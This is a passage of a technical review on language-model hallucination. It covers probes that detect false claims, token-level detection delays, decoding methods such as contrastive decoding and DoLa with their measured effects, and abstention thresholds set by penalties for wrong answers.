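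These are best cases because, for each model, Chakrabarti reports the best of a dozen settings, chosen after seeing the results. Four of the six models also had only about 20 answers each. In those four models, settings meant to increase the variance brought little or no benefit, which suggests that the direction of the change matters. But the software capped the increases, and in the two Llama models the cap turned them into reductions.

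A second experiment applied the intervention only between two consecutive false claims and prevented 21% to 60% of the second ones. Because all of these second claims had originally been false, almost any change to the sampling could have made some of them true. Without the intervention, 50% of Qwen3-8B's claims after a false claim were true, whereas the intervention made only 33% to 39% of the second claims true. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 32% without it and 21% to 28% with it. A fair test would compare the intervention with resampling the second claim from the unchanged model.

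The whole-answer result is still large enough to be worth explaining. Perhaps the procedure mostly removes rare, badly fitting tokens, which the listed settings allowed by sampling from the full distribution without truncation. Ordinary top-p or min-p sampling removes many such tokens without a second model.

The procedure is useful for studying errors but impractical as a decoder, because it needs the stronger model at every step, and a user who can run that model could let it write the answer instead. The procedure can also be wrong. Qwen3-32B, the stronger model in the Qwen experiments, has the error rates of 11% to 28% shown above, and δ is close to zero if both models have learned the same falsehood.

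### Is the variance invisible to the model?

Chakrabarti claims that the variance "has no model-readable component". The argument is that entropy, which can be computed from the model alone, appears in the formula for the KL divergence but not in the variance. Expanding the variance shows that this is wrong:

Var(δ) = Var(ln p) + Var(ln s) − 2 Cov(ln p, ln s)

The first term depends only on the model's own probabilities. It is 0.31 in the example with London at 80% and Paris at 20%. The other two terms require the stronger model, but so does most of the KL divergence.

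A quantity defined using a second model may still be predictable from the first. Both models process the same text, and the first model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally at each token) may contain information about where a stronger model's predictions would differ. Researchers look for this information with probes, which are small classifiers trained on hidden states.

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, trained probes on LLaMA 7B to predict when LLaMA 30B or 65B would be confident. They chose tokens at which the small model was uncertain, with an entropy of 2 to 3 bits. At some, the larger model was almost certain, which suggests that the small model lacked knowledge. At others, the larger model was just as uncertain, as after "Vänern is", which can continue in many ways. The probes distinguished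 these two kinds of token with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.94, compared with 0.54 for the small model's entropy.

Entropy could hardly perform well in this test, because the selected tokens all had similar entropy values. The test also left out tokens at which the larger model was moderately uncertain. When Ahdritz and colleagues included them, accuracy fell from about 85% to 75%. Still, the hidden states clearly contained information that entropy did not.

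They also found a signal that needs no training. They put a possible next word into the prompt and checked whether the model then repeated it. A model that lacks a fact should copy that word more readily than one choosing among several good continuations. The signal had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.71 for LLaMA models but was close to chance for Pythia models.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, got much worse results with a similar probe. They tried to predict the KL divergence between a model and a stronger one at each token, and scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. For the largest pair of Qwen models, R² was −1.35 for the probe, 0.10 for entropy and 0.54 for the disagreement between the two models in the pair.

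But the probe had only about 1,150 training examples, and hidden states consist of thousands of numbers, so it may have learned patterns specific to that sample. The pair's success is more informative because it suggests that comparing two models of similar size can reveal part of what a stronger model would show, although a single model's entropy worked better than the comparison for the smallest models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested. Neither study tried to predict the variance of δ or looked at what follows a false claim, so Chakrabarti's claim that this variance is invisible to the model remains untested.

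### Probes for long answers

A probe can also learn to predict falsehood directly. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built LongFact++ for this purpose. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and marked which names, dates, citations and other entities in the answers were false. The simplest probe then computes, for each token i with hidden state hᵢ,

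P(token i is part of a false entity) = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ is the logistic function from the earlier one-parameter model. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because often only one token is wrong, such as the one containing the last digits of a year. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's own weights. The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

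| Detector | LongFact (long answers) | HealthBench (long medical answers) | TriviaQA (short answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with LoRA adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The probes outperform the uncertainty measures most in long answers, but they need long answers for training. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long ones.

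These results combine first and later false entities, but the detectors probably detect at least some of the later ones. In Chakrabarti's comparison, 69% of Qwen3-8B's false claims directly followed another false claim. If a detector ranked those claims at random against true ones but ranked all other false claims perfectly, its AUROC would be 0.31 + 0.69 × 0.5 ≈ 0.65. The linear probe scored 0.85 for Llama 3.1 8B. The share of false claims that directly follow another may differ between the two models, but it would have to be below about 30% for such a detector to score 0.85.

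The best probe for the 70B model caught 72% of false entities in LongFact answers while flagging 10% of the correct ones. If one entity in ten were false, 44% of the flagged entities would be false. The labels, which Claude produced, also contain errors. In a test with planted mistakes, Claude found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged entities as false. The probes can also miss a false relation between real entities, such as a real prize credited to the wrong person.

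Some of the signal is in the text itself. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on one model detected false entities in another model's answers almost as well as in its own, usually losing 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses a separate observer model to read the answers and detect statements that a supplied source does not support. Its probe has an AUROC of 0.894 when all tasks are pooled and 0.859 when averaged over tasks. Pooling raises the score because some tasks produce more hallucinations than others, so the probe can score higher by recognising the task.

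A probe that reads only the last token can miss an early error, because the end of a false sentence may look like the end of a true one. Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *HD-NDEs*, therefore use a differential equation to model how the hidden states change over the whole sentence. With Llama 2 13B, this reached an AUROC of up to 0.90 on statements about cities, compared with 0.69 for a last-token probe. GPT-4o wrote the false statements by making small changes to true ones, for example "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", so the detector may have partly learned to recognise negation.

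*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that linear probes miss subtle changes in hidden states, so it uses a small neural network instead. But Obeso and colleagues' linear probes already achieve most of the improvement over entropy.

### First and later tokens of a false passage

Entropy drops within a false passage as well as after it. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) studied answers from four Llama 2 and Mistral models in RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the passages that a supplied source does not support. Entropy separated the first token of such a passage from supported tokens with an AUROC of almost 0.8. For later tokens in the passage, the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5.

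This is probably because the first token determines the passage's content, as with "Yangon" in Akarlar's experiment. It agrees with Chakrabarti's finding that entropy falls within a token. But Snel and Oh report the same pattern for false passages at different positions in an answer. A second false passage therefore tends to begin with a new rise in entropy, which a detector can use even if the earlier rise has faded.

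### How quickly a detector can react

Common accuracy scores do not measure whether a warning comes early enough. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) scores detectors by the tokens they label correctly. A detector that flags ten tokens of an eleven-token false passage has a recall of 91%, whether it misses the first token or the last.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measures the delay instead. In RAGTruth, the next token is unsupported 0.4% of the time after a supported token and 90.7% of the time after an unsupported one. This is again a two-state chain, and its unsupported passages last 1/(1 − 0.907), or about 11 tokens, on average. Accounting for earlier tokens beyond the most recent one improved the fit by less than 0.35% per added token.

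The classical method for such problems, CUSUM, keeps a running total of evidence. If f₁ and f₀ are the probability densities of the measurements Xₜ at unsupported and supported tokens, the total after token t is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln [f₁(Xₜ) / f₀(Xₜ)])

The detector raises an alarm when the total evidence crosses a threshold. Limiting false alarms to at most one per 100 tokens requires about ln 100 = 4.6 nats of evidence. Itkin estimates that the detector's 33 measurements, which include word statistics and the model's log probabilities, supply up to 3.5 nats per unsupported token. At that rate, any detector using these measurements would have an average delay of at least about 4.6/3.5 = 1.3 tokens.

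The best detector, a recurrent neural network combined with CUSUM, took 11.5 tokens. Its scores carried only 0.78 nats per token, and neither more measurements nor a different training objective helped. It caught only 24% of the false passages, and no detector in the comparison caught more than 40%. Even with the limit on false alarms, about 70% of fully supported answers of 120 tokens, a typical length in this dataset, would trigger at least one if false alarms were independent.

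Itkin's alarm has a delay of 11.5 tokens and the average false passage is 11 tokens long, so the alarm usually comes after the model has finished the false statement. Itkin analyses only the first false passage in each answer and doesn't use hidden states, which might supply more evidence per token. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses hidden states and treats hallucination as a state that develops over many reasoning steps rather than as a series of separate errors. It leaves open how a system should respond to a warning.

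## Do decoding methods make answers more accurate?

Decoding methods change the probabilities of candidate tokens before the model outputs one, whereas a detector can only flag text the model has already written. Decoding methods don't change the model's knowledge, so each relies on an assumption about how the probabilities of true and false continuations differ.

### Less randomness late in a sentence

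Top-p sampling allows as much randomness at the end of a sentence as at the start. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, suspect that late randomness does more harm. Almost any opening can lead to a true sentence, but after "Samuel Witwer's father is", few continuations are true. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore shrinks p with each token t of the sentence:

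pₜ = max(ω, p · λᵗ⁻¹)

The factor λ sets how fast p shrinks, and ω is a lower limit. After each full stop, p returns to its starting value. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the values are:

| Token in the sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 12 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pₜ | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

With the earlier probabilities for the word after "The battle that ensued", the rule would keep four candidate words if that word were the first token of a sentence, two if it were the third, and only "was" if it were the fourth or later. From the twelfth token on, the rule always picks the most likely token if its probability is at least 30%.

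This schedule assumes that the hazard rises within each sentence and drops back at the full stop. The tenth sentence gets as much randomness as the first, although facts exhaustion would make it riskier. A fact's place in the sentence is also only a rough guide to its risk. The sentence "In 1815, Ada Lovelace was born in London" puts the year near the start, where pₜ is still about 0.8, so the year is sampled with more randomness than the words after it.

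Lee and colleagues tested the method on a base model with 1.3 billion parameters. They counted a named entity as an error if it did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article.

| Decoding | Entity errors | Texts ending in repetition | Distinct four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.2% | 0.88 |
| Factual-nucleus, settings above | 42.1% | 7.1% | 0.55 |
| Greedy | 39.9% | 33.1% | 0.05 |

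Factual-nucleus sampling, which shrinks p as each sentence goes on, was almost as accurate as greedy decoding and much less repetitive. Lowering p for the whole text also reduced errors, but shrinking it gave fewer errors at the same diversity. The error measure is crude because it counts a true name as an error if the reference article omits it, and accepts a name that is in the article even when the claim about it is false.

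Greedy decoding had an error rate about 12.5 percentage points lower than top-p in models with 1.3, 8.3 and 530 billion parameters. But even without random sampling, the largest model got 20.9% of entities wrong, for example crediting the novel *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks. Further training helped more than the new decoding rule. When Lee and colleagues put the article's title before each training sentence and trained the small model only on the second half of the sentence, its error rate fell from 42.1% to 23.6% with the same decoding.

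### Contrasting a strong model with a weak one

Contrastive decoding looks for tokens that a strong model rates higher than a weak one does. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, score each token x by

score(x) = ln p_strong(x) − ln p_weak(x)

| Token | Strong model | Weak model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.18 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.69 |

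Token B has the highest score, although the strong model gives A the highest probability. The score would be unusable on its own, because a fourth token with a probability of 0.001 in the strong model and 0.00001 in the weak one would score ln 100 = 4.61, higher than all three. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the strong model gave the nonsensical continuation "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion, but the weak model's probability was nearly 40,000 times lower.

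The method therefore first discards every token whose probability in the strong model is below a fraction α of the top token's. Min-p sampling uses the same cut-off. With α = 0.1, the threshold here is 0.05, which removes the fourth token and keeps the other three. The cut-off also helps when the next token is obvious. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 99%, so its score is close to zero, but the method still picks it because no other token passes the cut-off.

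Contrastive decoding assumes that the weak model has the same tendencies to err as the strong model, but more strongly, and that the strong model favors correct answers more than the weak one does. This assumption fails for facts that both models have learned. Suppose the strong model gives Ada Lovelace's birthplace as London with 60% probability and Paris with 10%, while the weak model gives them 50% and 5%. Each answer's score is the natural log of its probability under the strong model divided by its probability under the weak one. London scores 0.18 and Paris 0.69, so the method replaces a correct answer with a false one.

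Li and colleagues wanted better stories and articles, and their human raters judged fluency and coherence. For coherence, the raters preferred contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as top-p sampling. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied a milder version to questions with right and wrong answers:

new probability ∝ p_strong · (p_strong / p_weak)^β

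With β = 0.5, tokens A, B and C get probabilities of 42%, 52% and 6%. O'Brien and Lewis used the base model LLaMA-65B as the strong model and a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the weak one. Accuracy rose from 51.0% to 56.8% on school maths problems but fell from 72.2% to 69.9% on trivia questions. The weak model may already give many popular facts a high probability, which the contrast then penalises.

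The method added only 3.25% more computation, but its results depended on the settings. With β = 1, maths accuracy fell to 44.6%, below the baseline, and using a weak model with 7 billion parameters also made results worse.

### Contrasting the layers of one model

A transformer processes each token in a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output becomes a next-token distribution. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, apply the same final conversion to earlier layers as well. Their method then does the following at each token:

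1. It computes a next-token distribution from each layer in a preselected group.
2. It picks the layer whose distribution differs most from the last layer's, measured by a symmetric relative of KL divergence.
3. It discards tokens below the same cut-off as before, with α = 0.1.
4. It scores the rest by the log of their probability at the last layer minus the log of their probability at the chosen layer.

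In one example, a model is asked for the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" is plausible at every layer, while "Olympia" gains probability in the later ones. If "Seattle" goes from 30% to 35% and "Olympia" from 5% to 30%, their scores (the natural log of each increase as a ratio) are 0.15 and 1.79, so "Olympia", the correct answer, ranks higher.

This works if factual knowledge enters in the later layers. Chuang and colleagues show that LLaMA-7B's predictions keep changing until the last layers at names and dates but settle earlier at words such as "was". But in *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined answers with an average token probability of at least 95% and found that both correct and false ones settled in roughly the last 15% of the layers. A late change may therefore show that the model is choosing a fact, but not whether its choice is correct.

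The original gains were nevertheless large. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the method raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points in four LLaMA base models. It increased the time per token by only 1% to 8%.

Part of this gain came from fewer refusals. The answer "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative, so a model can raise its combined score by answering more often, even if it also makes more false statements. The table shows this for LLaMA-33B. The last column is based on the assumption that every refusal counted as truthful.

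| Decoding | Refused | False | False among answers that were not refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.1% | 37.5% | 61% |
| Contrastive, with LLaMA-7B as the weak model | 62.7% | 18.5% | 50% |
| DoLa | 8.2% | 43.6% | 47% |

DoLa raised this model's combined score by 17 points, the largest gain among the four models, but also raised its share of false answers. That share fell in the other three models. Contrastive decoding halved the share of false answers, mainly by increasing refusals, whereas DoLa reduced refusals. A single score for decoding quality does not show these changes in refusals.

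### Results on instruction-tuned models

Even without a special decoding method, chatbots score higher than the base models in these experiments. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) compared 15 methods, mostly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows the share of TruthfulQA answers that a larger Llama model judged both truthful and informative. Each method has its own greedy-decoding baseline on the same questions.

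| Method | Questions | Greedy | Method | Change in points | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.3 | 817 | 61.1% | 62.1% | +1.0 | 1× |
| DoLa, best of seven settings | 200 | 61.0% | 60.0% | −1.0 | 1.3× |
| Contrastive decoding | 100 | 59.0% | 57.0% | −2.0 | 1× |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 200 | 61.0% | 73.0% | +12.0 | 1.5× |
| Short step-by-step reasoning | 200 | 61.0% | 75.0% | +14.0 | 0.5× |

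DoLa and contrastive decoding each lost only two questions, which is well within the noise. But a gain as large as the 12 to 17 points originally reported for DoLa should have been visible. Sun had to rewrite DoLa because the official code does not support this model, so differences between the two versions could also have affected the result.

Contrastive decoding again made the model more cautious. It raised the share of truthful answers from 66% to 93% but lowered the share of informative ones from 69% to 61%, a loss that doesn't show up if only false answers are counted. At higher strengths, the share of informative answers fell as low as 42% with no further gain in truthfulness.

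Sun also trained a small network to adjust the token probabilities. It changed 15.3% of the tokens, more than half of them function words such as "the". The changes were spread evenly over the answers instead of being concentrated at facts. Across all 817 questions, it scored 2.0 points lower than greedy decoding, with a 95% interval for the difference from −4.9 to +1.1.

The choice of judge changed the scores more than any of these token-level methods did. The same greedy answers scored 61.1% with the Llama judge, 50.6% with Qwen-235B and 39.4% with GPT-6 Astra. When the model criticised and rewrote its own answers, its score rose 3.1 points with the Llama judge but fell 3.9 with GPT-6 Astra. The disagreement came from rewrites that were longer than the original, perhaps because they gave a strict judge more chances to find an error. Sun could not repeat this check for step-by-step reasoning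 because the answers were lost, so the 12-point gain from that method was measured with only one judge.

Huang and colleagues separately tested DoLa on confident errors. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 4,422 factual questions, 324 of its answers were false but had an average token probability of at least 95%. DoLa removed 27 of these errors (8.3%) but also lost 2.9% of the correct answers. If the model had answered about half of the questions correctly, that loss would be about 60 correct answers, more than twice the number of confident errors removed.

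More favourable results come from multiple-choice tests, where the model rates given answers instead of writing its own. *LayerCake* (2025) reports average gains of 4.4, 3.7 and 6.4 points over greedy decoding on the three TruthfulQA measures for LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3 models. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DoLa raised LLaMA-7B from 25.3% to 34.6% on the strictest of these measures, but LLaMA-65B only from 30.8% to 33.3%. On another multiple-choice test, contrastive methods lowered Gemma-2-2B's score. Even when a method helps a model rank given answers better, it may not change what the model writes.

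### Contrasting predictions with and without a source

Models sometimes ignore a document in the prompt and answer from memory. Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced, runs the same model twice, with and without the document, and strengthens the difference:

new probability ∝ p_with · (p_with / p_without)^α

In one of the paper's examples, the question is how many World Cups Argentina has won. The document lists 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA still answers "Two". The table shows how α = 1 changes made-up probabilities for this case.

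| Answer | Without the document | With the document | After the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 80% | 50% | 16% |
| Three | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Four | 10% | 10% | 5% |

The method is designed to reduce statements that the source document does not support. It addresses false statements only indirectly, by relying on the document to be correct. If the document is wrong, the method makes a false answer more likely.

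NQ-Swap, a standard test, replaces the correct answer in a passage with another name and scores the replacement as correct, so a higher score means more statements that are false in the real world. Context-aware decoding raised LLaMA-30B's score on NQ-Swap from 9.6% to 37.7%. On the original passages, it raised the model's score from 23.8% to 34.0%, but lowered the score of FLAN-T5 11B, an instruction-tuned model, from 85.5% to 82.5%.

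Newer models show the same trade-off. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) tested six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen3, Llama and Mistral families, with Qwen3's thinking switched off. Compared with ordinary sampling, context-aware decoding gained 7.8 points on passages that contradict the model's memory and lost 2.1 points on ordinary passages. On the ordinary passages, it gave wrong answers to 7.1% of the questions that sampling had answered correctly. At these rates, it yields a net gain only if more than about 21% of passages contradict the model's memory, since 0.21 × 7.8 ≈ 0.79 × 2.1.

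Removing the document also changes the instruction, because "answer using the passage" no longer makes sense without one. Lee, Park and Lim therefore contrast the full prompt with two altered versions. One contains an unrelated passage, and the other tells the model to ignore the passage:

score = ℓ + 1.0 · (ℓ − ℓ_instruction) + 0.5 · (ℓ − ℓ_passage)

Here ℓ is the token's log probability with the full prompt, and the other two terms come from the altered prompts. The unrelated passage changed the predictions more than the altered instruction did, by a median factor of 22, but the instruction mattered mainly when the passage conflicted with the model's memory. The instruction term can therefore have a larger weight without doing much harm on ordinary passages.

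This version gained 7.2 points on contradictory passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones. It also raised the share of correct "unknown" replies from 44.1% to 50.0% when the passage did not contain the answer. It needs three predictions per token, while context-aware decoding needs two and sampling needs one.

### Gains from a weak baseline

A contrast can improve results without removing anything false. If the weaker prediction is completely flat, dividing by it changes nothing after rescaling, and the formula reduces to

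new probability ∝ p^(1 + β)

This is ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1/(1 + β), or 0.5 for β = 1. A contrastive method can therefore beat plain sampling just because it is less random. Lee, Park and Lim compared all their methods with sampling, so lower randomness could explain part of the small gain on ordinary passages.

Researchers have examined such side effects most closely in models that describe images, where the weaker prediction comes from the same model given a blurred image, a misleading instruction or less of the visual input. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) traced the gains on yes-or-no questions to the cut-off and to a general push towards "Yes", which happened to balance the answers on some datasets.

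Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested the cut-off separately from the contrast in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. Three models described 500 photographs, and the table shows the percentage of descriptions that mentioned at least one nonexistent object. The fourth row uses only the cut-off, α = 0.1, which both contrastive methods also include.

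| Decoding | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Contrast with a noisy image | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Contrast with the least useful image parts | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Cut-off alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best in all three models, and adding a contrast to the cut-off made the results worse in two of them. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrast in LLaVA with random noise of similar size, the figure fell from 57.2% to 51.4% for the first method and from 51.8% to 51.5% for the second. The contrast also raised the scores of nonexistent objects more often than it lowered them.

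The image results may not carry over to text. When O'Brien and Lewis sampled many solutions to each maths problem and took the most common answer, the full contrast helped but the cut-off alone did not. For factual questions, however, Sun's comparison with greedy decoding is consistent with the image results.

### Intervening only at uncertain tokens

All the methods so far act on every token. Other methods let the model write normally and intervene only when its entropy crosses a threshold. They can then search for evidence and add it to the context, continue from several candidate tokens in parallel and compare the results, or discard the last sentence and sample it again.

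Intervening only when the model is uncertain works if errors begin at uncertain tokens. They often do, since entropy tends to rise at the first token of an unsupported passage. But there is a trade-off between missed errors and unnecessary interventions. We can estimate it from Huang and colleagues' counts for about 22,000 factual questions, assuming for simplicity that the method intervenes when an answer's average token probability is below 95%.

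| Model | Wrong answers that trigger | Correct answers that trigger | All answers that trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 95% | 51% | 75% |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 84% | 30% | 60% |

With such a high threshold, the system would intervene on most questions, so it would save only modestly over intervening every time. A lower threshold would save more but miss more errors. Instruction tuning makes this trade-off worse. Across five pairs of models, the tuned version gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers above 95% as its base model.

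Resampling has a further limit. The new samples come from the same distribution, so a majority vote selects the model's more likely answer even more often, whether or not it is correct. For a question with two possible answers, the majority of nine independent samples is correct 73% of the time if each sample has a 60% chance of being correct, but only 27% of the time if that chance is 40%.

Voting suits maths, where wrong solutions tend to give many different answers. In O'Brien and Lewis's tests, taking the most common of 20 answers raised LLaMA-65B's accuracy from 51.0% to 68.0%, and adding contrastive decoding raised it to 74.0%, but sampling 20 answers takes about 20 times the computation of one. Voting helps much less with confident factual errors. In Huang and colleagues' test, voting over ten samples removed 22 of 324 such errors, and an entropy threshold removed 16. When the researchers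 sampled the tuned models again, 68.4% of confident errors came back with the same false name.

For longer answers, *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (2024) proposes sampling several versions of the next sentence, selecting one and repeating the process. This can reject a false sentence before later ones build on it. It would help more in calculations, where one error leads to others, than in biographies.

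Step-by-step reasoning increases the computation these methods add, because a method that needs two or three predictions per token must make them for every token of the chain of thought, which can run to thousands of tokens before the answer begins. The results above for instruction-tuned models come from direct answers or short reasoning, so they are weak evidence about models that write a long chain of thought. Such a model can also reconsider a wrong first guess in its written reasoning, so token-level correction may help it less.

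### Facts that neither prediction contains

Every contrastive score is a function of the probabilities that two predictions give the same token. If both predictions spread their probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays, the true date gets the same score as the 364 false ones. The chance of a correct answer then stays at 1 in 365, whatever layers, weights or temperature are used.

The cut-off adds a second limit, because a token survives only if its probability is at least a tenth of the top token's. When the top token has a probability above about 91% (1/1.1), all the others together have less than a tenth of that, so none survives. Contrastive decoding and DoLa with α = 0.1 therefore always choose a token that the model gives more than 91% probability, whether it is true or false. DoLa could still remove a few of the confident errors above, because their 95% was an average over the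 answer's tokens, and one of those tokens can have a much lower probability.

Many of these answers would still be wrong without the cut-off. In more than 35% of the confident errors that Huang and colleagues traced, the correct token ranked below 50th. A contrast strong enough to move it to first place would also raise many false tokens. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that DoLa "cannot correct misinformation acquired during training".

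Context-aware decoding avoids the first limit only because the prompt contains the fact. A web search does the same for questions that come without a source, because it gives the model new facts instead of reweighting the ones it already had.

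## Can abstention hold the error rate below a chosen level?

No decoding rule can recover a fact that the model lacks, but the model can decline to answer. Developers can encourage this by penalising wrong answers in tests and training. They can also use labelled examples to choose a confidence threshold below which answers are withheld. Only the threshold method guarantees that the error rate stays below a chosen level, and that guarantee holds only on average.

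### Why fitting text leads to guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that generating valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. The paper is the journal version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which contains the bound on birthdays.

Let E be a set of plausible false texts and V a set of valid ones, with |E| and |V| members. Any language model can serve as a classifier that accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Half of the test examples come from the training distribution, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors, and the other half are random picks from E. If the classifier is wrong on a share m of these examples, then

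error rate of the model's own text ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the shares of model output and training text that lie above the threshold. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its log loss just by rescaling the probabilities above the threshold.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately:

- **False texts that it accepts.** Each has a probability above 1/|E| in the model's output but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to m.
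- **Valid texts that it rejects.** If these make up a share b of the training text, they add b/2 to m. The model also places a share b of its own output below the threshold, give or take δ. Valid texts can fill at most |V|/|E| of that, since there are |V| of them with a probability of at most 1/|E| each. The rest must be false.

Suppose people answer a question about someone's birthday correctly 80% of the time and otherwise say "I don't know". There are two valid replies, the correct date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates.

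| Model | m | δ | Lower bound on errors | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the date but answers as often as people do | 40% | 0 | 79.5% | 79.8% |
| Always says "I don't know" | 40% | 80 points | none | 0% |
| Has the date and answers as often as people do | 0% | 0 | none | 0% |

The first model has learned how often people answer but not what they know, so it guesses among 365 dates. The second avoids the bound by abstaining far more often than people do. δ compares the model with its training text, not with the truth, so a large δ doesn't mean that the model's confidence is unreliable. Adding "I don't know" replies to the training text is not enough by itself, because people's gaps in knowledge differ from the model's.

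### Facts that appear once

The bound for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, follows from this result. Let s be the share of N training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With s = 20%, 364 wrong dates and δ = 0, the lower bound on the error rate is 18.9% for a billion examples and 7.7% for a million. For 10,000 examples the bound is negative, so it rules out no error rate. Kalai and colleagues give an algorithm that nearly matches the bound, with an error rate of at most about 20% for a billion examples.

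The share of the training data made up of facts that appear only once estimates how often a new question will concern a fact the data never covered, a result that goes back to Alan Turing. The model may well answer correctly about the facts that appear once.

The theorem assumes that the facts are random and independent, that each has one possible wording, and that test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the training text contains falsehoods or the facts have several wordings. But errors could fall below the bound if a model can infer one fact from others, as it often can with a person's native language.

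The share s explains some errors better than others. Country capitals appear many times in training text, and models rarely get them wrong. References to publications also tend to appear repeatedly, yet models often invent them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may represent such facts poorly.

Their example of a poor model predicts each word from only the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model gives "her mind" the same probability after each. If the two prompts are equally common, at least half of its completions are wrong, however much training data it has.

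In all of these bounds, an answer with one or more falsehoods counts as a single error. The bounds apply to long answers too, but they don't predict whether the falsehoods come early or late in the answer.

### Tests that reward guessing

Further training could teach a model to abstain, but most tests discourage abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, an answer with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine give essentially no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

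The effect appears on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and left the rest unanswered. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy alone, although it made almost four times as many errors.

When told in the prompt that only correct answers count, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. It answered an extra 61.7% of the questions and gained 5.8 points, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right. It had therefore mostly abstained where it would have been wrong.

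### A penalty that sets the threshold

A penalty for wrong answers makes abstention worthwhile. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. With confidence c, the expected score of answering is

c − (1 − c) · L

This is positive when c is above L/(1 + L). To make t the threshold, set L/(1 + L) = t, which gives

L = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the penalties for a wrong answer are 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 preprint gives 2 for t = 0.75, but the journal version has 3.) At a penalty of 3, an answer with 80% confidence has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and one with 70% confidence has 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. Giving a credit of t for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive to answer only when confidence exceeds t.

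Many school exams have long used penalties of this kind. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, so that the same model can abstain more or less often as the penalty requires. They also propose adding these penalties to established benchmarks instead of creating new ones for hallucination.

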